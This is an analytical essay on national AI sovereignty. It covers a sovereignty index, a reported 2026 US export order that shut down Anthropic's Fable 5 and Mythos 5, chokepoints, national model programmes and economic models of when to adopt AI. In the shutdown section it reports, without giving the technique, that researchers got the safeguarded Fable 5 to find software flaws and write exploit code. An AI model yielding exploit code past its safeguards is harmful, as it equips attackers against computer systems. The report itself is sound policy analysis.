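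Requiring data to be stored at home has a similar weakness. Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI* that a foreign company can still manage the data. They add that control can weaken after a model is in service, as updates and connections to outside services create new foreign dependencies.

### A formula for sovereignty

Singh and Sengupta, who work at the consultancy Accenture, treat sovereignty as a matter of degree and propose a way to calculate how much of it a country should buy. Their imaginary planner scores the country from 0 to 1 on four pillars: data, computing power, control over models, and norms, meaning how well AI fits local languages and values. The sovereignty index is a weighted average:

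sovereignty = (w₁ × data) + (w₂ × computing) + (w₃ × models) + (w₄ × norms)

The weights add up to 1 and reflect the government's priorities. Spending raises each score, but every extra dollar adds less than the one before. The model score also gets a bonus equal to a constant times the data score times the computing score, because data and chips are each of little use for training without the other.

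Suppose a country weights the pillars equally, the constant is 0.5, and the government buys enough chips to raise its computing score from 0.4 to 0.6.

| Pillar | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Computing | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Models | 0.20 + (0.5 × 0.60 × 0.40) = 0.32 | 0.20 + (0.5 × 0.60 × 0.60) = 0.38 |
| Norms | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sovereignty index | 0.455 | 0.52 |

The chips raise the model score as well as the computing score. If the country's data score had been 0.1, the same purchase would have added 0.01 to the model score instead of 0.06. Singh and Sengupta therefore advise India to match its spending on language data with time on its public chips.

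The planner also chooses a level of openness from 0 (isolation) to 1 (full participation in foreign research, cloud services and models). Openness brings benefits that gradually level off, and a cost of exposure that rises in a straight line. The planner then maximises

welfare = α × sovereignty + (1 − α) × benefit of openness − λ × cost of exposure

within a fixed budget. The policy weight α sets how much the government cares about sovereignty compared with openness, and λ is its sensitivity to risk. If the benefit is g × ln(1 + k × openness) and the cost is p × openness, the best level is

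openness = (1 − α)g / λp − 1/k

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. With g = 1, k = 4 and λp = 0.5, a government with α = 0.5 should choose an openness of 0.75. At α = 0.7 the answer falls to 0.35, and at α = 0.9 it is 0.

Singh and Sengupta conclude that isolation and full openness are rarely the best options. The formula alone does not establish this, because α = 0.9 led to isolation and cutting λp to 0.2 at α = 0.5 would lead to full openness. The conclusion depends on which parameter values are realistic, and nobody has measured them.

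The one numerical test they suggest has a related problem. They assume India's α is about 0.7 and use a 1987 estimate that raising a rupee of public money costs the economy 1.54 to 2.17 rupees. Dividing that cost by 0.7 gives a threshold of 2.2 to 3.1 that spending on sovereignty should clear. But the index is a score between 0 and 1, so the threshold is meaningless until somebody decides how many rupees a point of sovereignty is worth.

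The index also omits much of what a government would want to know. A country that chooses isolation keeps its computing score even if it buys all its chips abroad. A country with full marks for data, models and norms but no computers would score 0.75 and be unable to run anything. A government could raise its norms score by training a chatbot to praise its president. In the index, the harm from exposure rises smoothly with openness, but dependence on a supplier may do no harm for ten years and then a great deal on the day access is cut off. Assurances from the supplier can reduce this risk, but a planner still has to judge how far to trust them.

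### The June 2026 shutdown

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model (*Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

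Former White House AI adviser David Sacks says that the government asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use two of its models. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models remained available.

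Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in law. The company said new releases would essentially halt if every developer had to recall models over such a narrow weakness.

Politicians in allied countries were alarmed. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it (Nolan, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, 2026). Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. At the G7 summit on 17 June, French President Emmanuel Macron said it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier AI, but called their response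 "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). The leaders also discussed supplying the best models through trusted partners (Bloomberg, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models*, 2026).

The first trusted partners the United States chose were American. On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but left Fable 5 blocked, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). According to Bove, more than 100 US companies and federal agencies received Mythos 5.

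On the same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to only about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The White House had asked for the limit. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the long-term default.

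The Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with the government on procedures for future models. The commerce secretary reserved the right to reimpose the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

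Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that, as NATO leaders prepared to meet in Ankara in July, the US government was still deciding which allies could use the models most capable of cyberattack and defence. The EU waited into late summer, judging by Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

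### What the shutdown proved and what remains disputed

The shutdown showed that one government can cut off access to a leading model worldwide within hours, even for users in allied countries. Business customers' contracts generally gave them no remedy. Washington and Anthropic then negotiated the terms for restoring the models, and the countries that had lost access had no formal part in the decision.

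When users lost access to Fable 5, Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed available. Most users therefore lost only what Fable 5 did better than the next best model, so the episode did not show what losing AI altogether would be like.

Christakis rejects the claim by some European politicians that the order was a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, including Americans. When Anthropic refused, export law was the strongest tool available. Export law distinguishes between Americans and foreigners, but American users lost access to the models too.

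This account explains the events of 12 June convincingly but is less complete on what followed, because from 26 June selected American organisations had access to Mythos 5 again and organisations in allied countries did not. The motive matters for diplomacy, since a government that meant no harm may agree to exempt its allies next time, but it matters less to a hospital that has to replace the model the same evening.

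People also still disagree about how dangerous Amazon's technique was. Sacks said it enabled "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic tried the same demonstration on eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could reproduce it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Christakis cites a New York Times report that some officials involved later considered the document that prompted the alarm misleading.

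Others suspect that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions another possible reason, a fear that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but that report comes from a single source.

The legal basis was new as well. According to Mayer Brown, a law firm, the Commerce Department had concluded in three published opinions that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power. Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the government's authority plausible for the model's weights but much less clear for ordinary use over the internet. A customer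 with employees in Canada asked a court to strike down the order.

OpenAI had no order to challenge. A White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that developers need no permission and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". But a developer that has just seen a rival lose its two best models has a strong reason to agree to a request.

### Chokepoints

Woodward and Rogoyski explain the episode with an idea from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Some global networks run through a few hubs, such as the messaging system that banks use for international payments. A state with authority over a hub can cut others off from the network, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also monitor what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect.

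In AI, the hubs are a few developers and the cloud services that deliver their models. The Commerce Department had to send only one letter to reach every user of Fable 5.

The panopticon effect also concerns importing states, though it drew less attention in June. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attacks, and it promised to report malicious activity to the US government. Neither measure means that American officials read a foreign ministry's requests, but a ministry that sends confidential text to such a service has to trust both the company and the US government.

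Controlling access to a technology gives a country less leverage over others when they have good alternatives. A country that loses access to closed AI models can switch to open-weight models if it has the computers to run them, and is then set back only as far as those models lag behind the closed ones.

Using a chokepoint also encourages others to find a way round it. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington, and China built BeiDou. An essay from the think tank CEPA argues that the June order likewise sent European and Asian customers looking for other suppliers, including Chinese ones. That is plausible, but customers who move to Chinese models may face another chokepoint, because Beijing could stop its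 companies from releasing new weights.

### The case against pursuing sovereignty

The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers disagreed about how to respond to the shutdown. Some called for huge joint investment in European AI. Others answered that Europe cannot compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. The first group wanted independence, and the second wanted assured access. Most criticism of AI sovereignty concerns independence.

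One objection is that projects meant to reduce reliance on American companies often increase it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the CNAS index, in which about 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Countries that build data centres to avoid using American cloud services usually equip them with American chips.

Replacing dependence on foreign cloud services with dependence on imported chips can still be worthwhile, because an American order can stop a cloud service within hours, while installed chips keep running when exports stop. If the country also has a model to run on those chips, it has perhaps a few years to find replacements before its equipment is out of date.

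Critics also warn of fragmented markets. If thirty countries each require local clouds and data, a small software firm must meet thirty sets of rules, and each country's developers have less varied data to train on. Singh and Sengupta expect bans on foreign cloud providers to hurt smaller economies most. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that talk of a race helps the companies that build the technology. She questions whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost and prefers smaller models and alliances.

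Actual policy is often milder than this criticism implies. The cloud rules that the European Commission proposed in June 2026 would apply a strong sovereignty standard to only about 10% of contracts and leave the rest open to all suppliers. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble". Countries can also share the expense. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, urged the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Pooling avoids some duplication but makes each member depend on the others.

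The most serious objection to AI sovereignty is that governments can use it to restrict speech. China's political rules for public chatbots are an exercise of sovereignty in the sense of legal control. A government that ran its country's only chatbot could decide which topics the chatbot refused to discuss and record who had asked about them. Citizens can get around such limits if they can reach foreign models, but a policy of independence could end that access.

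Defenders of sovereignty reply that dependence on foreign AI also poses dangers to democracy. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Fortune that the aim is a world in which "no one country can use technology to dominate the others". Foreign developers also set limits on speech, and voters in an importing state cannot vote them out.

This reply is a stronger argument for having several suppliers than for state control of chatbots. A government can keep an open-weight model ready for its hospitals and power companies without restricting which chatbots people use at home. To do that, it needs computers, staff and a copy of the weights, but no new power over what the model may tell the public.

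## Whether a home-built model secures national control and values

Many governments want a national model rather than just a stored copy of a foreign one. The state builds or adapts a national model to serve the country's own languages, laws or aims. These governments reason that another government can cut off a foreign system, as the United States did in June 2026, and that a foreign system may carry foreign values. A country with its own model would escape both problems if the model is good enough for people to use and worth what it costs.

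By June 2026, CNAS's Sovereign AI Index listed 184 state-backed AI projects. About 59% build infrastructure such as data centres, 32% build models and 9% build data collections. The ten largest spenders account for roughly 90% of the disclosed money, and nearly two-thirds comes from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Japan. These totals combine announced plans with money already spent, so they reflect what governments hope to build more than what exists.

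### What it costs to train or adapt a model

The cost of the chips and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, according to figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. A cluster of 100,000 chips, a normal size for frontier work in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Adapting an existing open-weight model costs a few million dollars.

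Yesterday's frontier gets cheap quickly, because better training methods halve the computing needed for a given result about every eight months. Suppose a frontier model costs $500 million to train today. At the growth rate above, the frontier model of two years ago cost about $41 million. Two years contain three halvings, so the same result now takes an eighth of the computing:

$500 million ÷ 3.5² ≈ $41 million

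$41 million ÷ 8 ≈ $5 million

A country can therefore match the frontier of two years ago for a hundredth of what a frontier model costs today. But the leading developers use the better methods too, and they spend the savings on larger models. If the country's budget stayed at $5 million, the model it built a year later would be about two and a half years behind the frontier.

This calculation assumes that both trends continue. Cheaper chips would shorten the lag a little, and the growth in frontier spending may slow as power and capital run short. The calculation also assumes that the country's engineers know what frontier developers know. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that money alone can buy that knowledge.

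A cheap model trained from scratch, with a lag of two years, is much further behind the closed frontier than the best open-weight model, which trailed by about three months in December 2026. A government that trains one gets a weaker system than it could have downloaded for free, so the extra expense is justified only if it brings some benefit other than capability.

Governments are training their own models despite the cost. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that the number of national models trained from scratch has roughly doubled every year, to about 40% of all model projects, because governments fear losing access to foreign providers. All of these models are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

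### Five national programmes

| Programme | Design | Use or intended use | Foreign parts that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE: Falcon, Jais and K2 Think | Open-weight models, alongside very large data centres | Promoting Arabic culture | American chips and expertise, US export conditions |
| South Korea: A.X K1 | 519 billion parameters, trained from scratch | Korean industry, government and universities | Nvidia chips |
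| India: Sarvam | Text, speech and images, trained on Indian data | Health care and education, with the aim of covering 22 languages | American chips and cloud services |
| Switzerland: Apertus | Trained from scratch and fully open to inspection | Translating confidential documents in the canton of Ticino | Imported chips |
| Singapore: SEA-LION | Since its second version, further training of foreign open-weight models | 11 languages of Southeast Asia | Base models and chips |

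Joshi (2026) writes in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* that the UAE has reportedly invested $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024. At first it worked with both American and Chinese companies. In 2023 the Biden administration put it on an export restrictions list because of its ties to Chinese technology firms, many of which it then gave up. It has since secured American chips and a framework for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus. In return it accepted US export conditions and limits on working with China, and aligned its security standards with Washington's. It also hosts American supercomputers and invests in American firms, which gives the United States a reason not to cut it off.

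The UAE therefore has more assured access than before, but Joshi concludes that it has mostly replaced reliance on Beijing with deeper reliance on Washington. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) includes aligning with one of the two AI superpowers among its four approaches. Alignment is quick and spares a country much of the cost of development. But Chatham House warns that the country may have to adopt the superpower's standards and values even when they conflict with its own, which is one of the outcomes a national model is supposed to prevent.

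Abu Dhabi also has a $3.54 billion "sovereign AI cloud", which is meant to keep government data inside the emirate. The American company Oracle operates it, with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. Chatham House notes that the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data they store abroad. Storing the data in Abu Dhabi therefore does not by itself prevent the US government from obtaining it. Song and colleagues call such products "sovereignty as a service" and argue that they can deepen the dependence they appear to reduce.

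In June 2025 South Korea announced $75 billion for a more ambitious goal, "full-stack" sovereignty, meaning that no critical part of an AI system would depend on a foreign company or government. A.X K1 does not meet that standard because it relied on Nvidia chips, although Rebellions, a member of the consortium that built it, makes AI chips. The consortium also published the model's weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change them, so South Korea has no control over who uses the model, even though it decided how the model was trained.

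India's public computing programme had 38,000 AI chips in early 2026, all from American firms. The Emirati company G42 has agreed to add a supercomputer in India, funded with Emirati money, built with American chips and subject to Indian data rules. India will decide what the supercomputer does, but it will still need American permission to get the next generation of chips.

In CNAS's index, the share of infrastructure and model projects that disclose no foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August 2026. This is weak evidence of growing independence, because a project can use foreign parts without having a foreign partner. The partners listed for A.X K1, for example, are all Korean.

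### What home training adds to security of supply

No foreign government can withdraw South Korea's home-built model, A.X K1. The same is true of a downloaded copy of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, as long as the country has the computers to run it. Fear of a cut-off is therefore a good reason to store strong open-weight models and buy chips, but a weaker reason to train a model from scratch.

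Training models domestically does help if foreign developers stop publishing new weights. A country with experienced engineers could then build a successor to its stored model, though it would be worse than frontier models. If the United States also stopped selling the country chips, it could train only on those already installed.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to plan for the possibility that politics could change the availability of any particular open model, and to keep lawfully obtained weights together with the computers needed to run them. They describe a national capability that trails the frontier as a minimum. It can, for instance, sort security alerts and review code, but it may not be enough against an attacker with a better model.

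### National models with a foreign base

Most national models whose origins are public are adapted from foreign base models, about three-fifths of which are American. Chinese base models were rare before 2025. CNAS reports that by mid-2026 national projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE were using Alibaba's Qwen. The Chinese company 01.AI helped Kazakhstan build its national model, AlemLLM, reportedly on a proprietary Chinese base model.

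A country that adapts a foreign model has only partial control over it. The country runs the model under its own law, decides which requests the model refuses and trains it in local languages. But it does not choose the original training text, and it cannot make the next version of the base model. A Qwen-based model in Cairo would keep working if Egypt's relations with China broke down, but it might still describe Taiwan as Beijing does.

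An American base model raises the same problem, but it is harder to notice. Few officials in Cairo would think to check whether a Llama-based model gives American answers about family or religion. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) describes a similar division in the "sovereign AI" that the Trump administration offers other countries. The partner country decides how the system is set up and which rules govern it, while the chips, frontier models and cloud services it runs on remain American or under American control.

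A country can reduce its dependence on any one base model by being ready to switch to another. Singapore, which built the second SEA-LION on Llama, now has a project that uses Qwen. The local text, the test questions and the people who know how to use them carry over from one base model to the next, but governments fund these least. Only 5% of the new projects in the first half of 2026 were about data, and one government in five in the index backs a project with an explicit data component.

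### Whether national models follow national law and values

Governments often promise AI that fits national values in their national strategies, but Chatham House finds that they use "national values" to mean anything from public benefit to ideas about political organisation. Some governments mainly want to control a model's output about them.

Many of the reported successes involve language and local knowledge. Madhyamam's *Governments bet big on sovereign AI, but experts warn of costly missteps* reports that Malaysia's ILMUchat can distinguish Georgetown in Penang from its American namesake, and that Apertus has learned that the Swiss write "ss" where Germans write "ß". These abilities are useful, but a model can have them and still answer questions about religion or authority the way an American would.

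The Indian developer Soket AI found that American models gave confusing legal advice even after adaptation to Indian law. Soket is developing an Indian alternative, so it has an interest in that result. The finding also does not show whether an Indian model would do better on the same questions.

Training a model domestically does not guarantee that it will reflect the country's own views. South Korea's Solar Pro 4 leaned further toward China than some Chinese models did. Where the state controls the press, a model trained on local text may reflect the government's views instead of the public's.

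A foreign model can also give answers closer to a country's survey responses when told to answer as someone from that country, as OpenAI's newer models did for most countries. Adding that instruction takes almost no effort, so a national model has to do better than a foreign model given it.

A government could test this by giving the same questions to three systems:

- the national model
- the foreign model it was built from or, if it was trained from scratch, a leading open-weight model
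- the best available closed model, with instructions to follow local law and customs.

Local lawyers would mark the legal answers without knowing which system wrote them. Researchers would take the questions about values from a national survey and compare the models' answers with the public's. Some of these questions should cover issues on which the public disagrees with the government, because otherwise a model that repeats official positions would score well. If the national model scores barely higher than the base model it was adapted from, the adaptation has achieved little.

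### Whether people use the models and gain from them

A country benefits from a model only if people use it. Chatham House argues that national models could increase public trust in AI, but lists investment, regulation, access to data and user adoption as obstacles. A national chatbot for the general public has to compete with ChatGPT, which is more capable and already well known.

National models do better on narrower tasks. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the adapted model outperformed Meta's Llama Scout. A model well below the frontier can therefore be good enough for real government work. But the canton may not have needed a Swiss model, because Llama Scout can also run on the canton's own computers and might have improved with the same training.

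Sarvam lets rural patients in India get medical advice, book appointments and consult doctors through WhatsApp, Joshi writes. People who speak a language that the leading models handle badly may find a weaker model more useful if it handles their language better. But a health ministry would need to know how many patients use the service and how often its advice is wrong. SEA-LION's head, Leslie Teo, says the aim is to represent Southeast Asia's cultures, not to replace global models.

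Whether a national model's benefits exceed its cost depends heavily on which kind a country chooses. Suppose a government spends $5 million adapting an open-weight model, and 20,000 officials each save one more hour a month than they would with the unadapted version. If an hour of their time costs $25, the gain is $6 million a year, and the project pays for itself in ten months. A $500 million model trained from scratch would take more than 80 years to pay for itself through the same savings, so its main justification would have to be insurance or national security.

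Many projects may not achieve even modest savings. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance notes that many national efforts lack clear funding and technical expertise. In *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (2026), Wyckoff, Kyosovska and colleagues warn of duplicated or stranded public investment. Duplication is a particular risk when thirty governments each pay for a model that is worse than one they could all download for free.

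### Models that several countries build together

Researchers at Cambridge University's Bennett School have proposed an "Airbus for AI", a public company in which countries such as Germany, Japan and South Korea would pool resources to compete with American and Chinese developers. If a frontier model costs $1 billion to $3 billion in late 2027, ten countries could fund one for $100 million to $300 million each. Several governments and AI companies have reportedly shown interest.

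The comparison with Airbus is only partly encouraging, because an airliner can sell for decades while a frontier model loses its lead within months. The members would therefore have to agree on a larger budget almost every year. They would also need somewhere to train their models. The EU plans several "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each, but Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a single American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has about 550,000. Europe would have to import the chips and pay roughly double the American price for industrial electricity.

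According to Madhyamam, the Malaysian AI strategist Tzu Kit Chan warns that many national AI projects risk "burning through huge sums without tangible results", and would rather governments invest in safety and governance. Critics like him doubt that pooling money would be enough to close the gap.

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that Washington would accept a joint open-weight model that follows about four months behind the frontier. He argues that American companies would have only four months to sell each new model before a free one undercut it, and that American security agencies would have the same short time to prepare before criminals and hostile states had the same abilities.

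However, Chinese developers already release open-weight models about that far behind the frontier, so a joint model would not create the problem Leicht describes. But Washington has more influence over its allies than over China, and it could threaten to cut off their chip supply.

A joint model would also do more to secure countries' supply of AI than to reflect their values. Germany, Japan and South Korea disagree on many questions a model has to answer, and so would any larger group. Partner countries could share the expensive pretraining and each do their own post-training. OpenEuroLLM, a European project, already works roughly this way by developing multilingual models that others can adapt for local uses.

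Not everyone at the Bennett School favours a shared frontier model. Siyi Liu (2026) argues in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that AI independence is unattainable and that countries should form partnerships around complementary strengths.

### Four scenarios for AI progress

The value of a national model also depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) derives four scenarios from two uncertainties: how fast the frontier advances, and how much better the best systems are than open or cheap alternatives (the frontier premium). Each scenario favours a different strategy.

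| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | *Adopt for Advantage*: adapt cheap models and spread their use. A national model stays useful for years. | *Tiered Access*: negotiate for access to the best systems. A national model is a fallback for essential services. |
| **Fast progress** | *Transform or Die*: reorganise work quickly and keep changing to newer models. A model trained from scratch soon becomes obsolete. | *Chokepoint World*: hold something that the leading country needs. A national model falls further and further behind. |

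The advice in *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) makes most sense when the premium is small. The paper argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In late 2026, progress was fast and the general premium was a matter of months, which is closest to *Transform or Die*. Cyber defence looked more like *Chokepoint World*, because open-weight models lagged further behind and the United States had already restricted access.

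Countries can lose access they have negotiated. Less than two weeks before the June 2026 order, Anthropic had extended its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, and the order cut them off too. In *Chokepoint World*, Winter-Levy therefore recommends that some countries find a position in the AI supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to exclude them. Such leverage is valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable in those that most threaten middle powers. But it can take decades to build, as with Taiwan, whose position dates back to semiconductor investments in the early 1980s.

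Some Europeans hope to gain leverage faster by offering American companies permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks to build data centres in Europe, in exchange for access to the companies' models. Leicht has also suggested combining Europe's industrial data and skills with American frontier models. The economist Cristina Caffarra argues in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) that such integration would lead to further capture by American companies.

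A data centre gives its host country more leverage when its owner can't easily do without it. Nobody can replace ASML's most advanced machines, but an American developer can choose among many countries before it builds. The host's position improves once the buildings and chips are in place, so a government that wants guaranteed access should get it in writing before it grants the permits.

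## How fast to adopt when harm is uncertain and hard to reverse

Whether a government buys a foreign model or builds its own, it has to decide how quickly to adopt AI in schools, hospitals and offices. Slow adoption gives up some of the gains, but fast adoption may be impossible to reverse if the technology turns out to be harmful. Economists have built several models of this choice. Most of the numbers in them are assumptions, so a government cannot use them to determine when to adopt AI, but it can use them to identify which facts should speed up or slow down adoption.

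### A model of gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which every sector starts with an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning it turns out to have seriously harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks. At first nobody knows whether it will, but a planner who waits becomes more confident that it won't with each year that passes without a disaster.

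If the disaster happens, some sectors that adopted the new technology can return to the old one, but others cannot, so the damage continues. For example, secondary schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after finding that they harm learning.

A sector should adopt the new technology when

αQN − QO > μλη[QO/(ρ − gO) − (α − δ)QN/(ρ − gN)]

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
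| QO | Quality of the old technology, which equals the sector's yearly output with it | 1 |
| QN | Quality of the new technology | 1.2 |
| α | How well the new technology suits the sector | 1 |
| δ | Yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of QN | 1.5 |
| μ | Believed chance that there will ever be a disaster | to be found |
| λ | Yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if there is one | 0.1 (ten years on average) |
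| η | Chance that the sector cannot switch back | 0.5 or 0.1 |
| ρ | Discount rate, by which a later gain counts for less than an earlier one | 0.05 |
| gO, gN | Yearly growth of the old and the new technology | 0.01, 0.03 |

The left side is the extra output from adopting now, which is 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 a year. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck. Dividing a yearly amount by the discount rate minus its growth rate gives the value today of receiving it forever. The old technology is therefore worth 1/0.04 = 25. Being stuck with the harmful new one is worth −0.5 × 1.2/0.02 = −30, so a sector that gets stuck loses 55. The condition becomes

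0.2 > μ × 0.1 × η × 55 = 5.5μη

If there is a 50% chance that adoption can't be reversed, the sector should wait until the estimated chance of disaster is below about 7%. If there is only a 10% chance that it can't be reversed, an estimated chance of disaster of about 36% is tolerable.

If the government initially believes that a disaster is 20% likely, it should adopt the new technology at once when η = 0.1 but wait about six years when η = 0.5. By then, its estimate has fallen to 12%, and the technology has improved enough to make that risk tolerable.

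### Lock-in

The condition multiplies the chance of disaster by the chance of getting stuck, so cutting the chance of getting stuck to a fifth makes a five times higher chance of disaster acceptable. A government often knows little about the chance of disaster, but it can do a good deal to reduce lock-in, the difficulty of leaving a system once work, data and skills depend on it. It can do this without knowing which harm to expect.

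The model implies that a sector with less than a 3.6% chance of getting stuck should adopt even if a disaster is certain to come one day, because it would collect the gains until then and almost surely switch back. This is a weakness in the model. It counts no damage in sectors that can switch back, yet a hospital that abandons a faulty system cannot undo the harm to patients it has already treated.

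The model also treats the chance of getting stuck as fixed, although it probably rises with use. One reason, modeled in *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), is that heavy reliance on AI can weaken people's ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. Users bear only part of that loss, so they adopt more AI than is best for society, though moderate use can benefit both users and society. A tax office that has employed no human assessors for ten years could not go back to them in a month, even if its contract with the AI supplier allowed it.

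Private firms have a similar reason to adopt too early. In the example above, a firm that would bear 1.1 of the 1.5 in damage would adopt once the chance of disaster fell below 13%, while society would prefer it to wait until the chance fell below 7%. A tax equal to the expected damage to others would correct this. At a 10% chance of disaster, the tax would be 0.12 a year, a tenth of what the sector produces with the new technology.

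A single tax rate for all sectors cannot correct the order in which they adopt the technology. A social media company might adopt first because disinformation is profitable, even though the public harm is large. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider what they call a regulatory sandbox, in which sectors with little potential for harm choose freely and the most dangerous ones must wait until a set date. Both policies require the government to know roughly which sectors are dangerous.

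### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

If the new technology in the example improved by 4% a year instead of 3%, the best wait would rise from six years to nearly eight, even though a better technology should be more attractive. In the model, damage grows in proportion to the technology's abilities, so a sector that got stuck would suffer more damage each year. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's total value in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of it.

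The result holds only if the damage would exceed what the new technology produces. When the damage is smaller, faster progress justifies faster adoption. So the argument applies much more to AI that runs a power grid than to AI that sorts letters.

For a more realistic case, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They also assume that half of the sectors would be unable to stop using the technology after a disaster, and that damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Adoption then takes about 40 years to reach every sector if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. These periods deserve little weight because the assumed range of damage leaves out every low-risk use of AI. The order of adoption, with the least dangerous sectors first, is more useful to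 a government than the timing.

### When only use reveals the harm

In this model, people learn whether the technology is dangerous as time passes, even if nobody uses it. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans instead assumes that a country discovers a harm only by using AI, and that wider use makes discovery more likely.

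Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, damage of 4 in each. The second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. A government that could learn nothing would adopt only if it thought harm less than 25% likely. If a government thinks harm 28% likely but can learn from use and switch back, full adoption loses 0.12 on average in the first period. But the 72% chance that AI proves safe and brings a benefit of 1 in the second period is worth 0.65 today, so the government should adopt at once, partly to learn whether AI is harmful.

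If switching back is impossible, full adoption of AI has an expected loss of 0.23. Adopting it in about two-fifths of the economy has a small expected gain of 0.03, because this reveals some of the danger while limiting how much of the economy is stuck with AI.

The table shows how first-period adoption differs between a government that can learn and one that cannot. An optimist here is a government that would adopt based on what it already knows, and a pessimist is one that would not.

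| How harm comes to light | If the country can switch back | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for optimists, possibly faster for pessimists |
| Through time or laboratory tests | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Both kinds of learning are realistic. Gans notes that laboratories can screen medicines and building materials, but that tests are less informative when people change their behaviour in response to a technology. For example, an examiner can measure whether a chatbot answers chemistry questions correctly, but finding out whether pupils stop studying once they have it requires observing them in schools.

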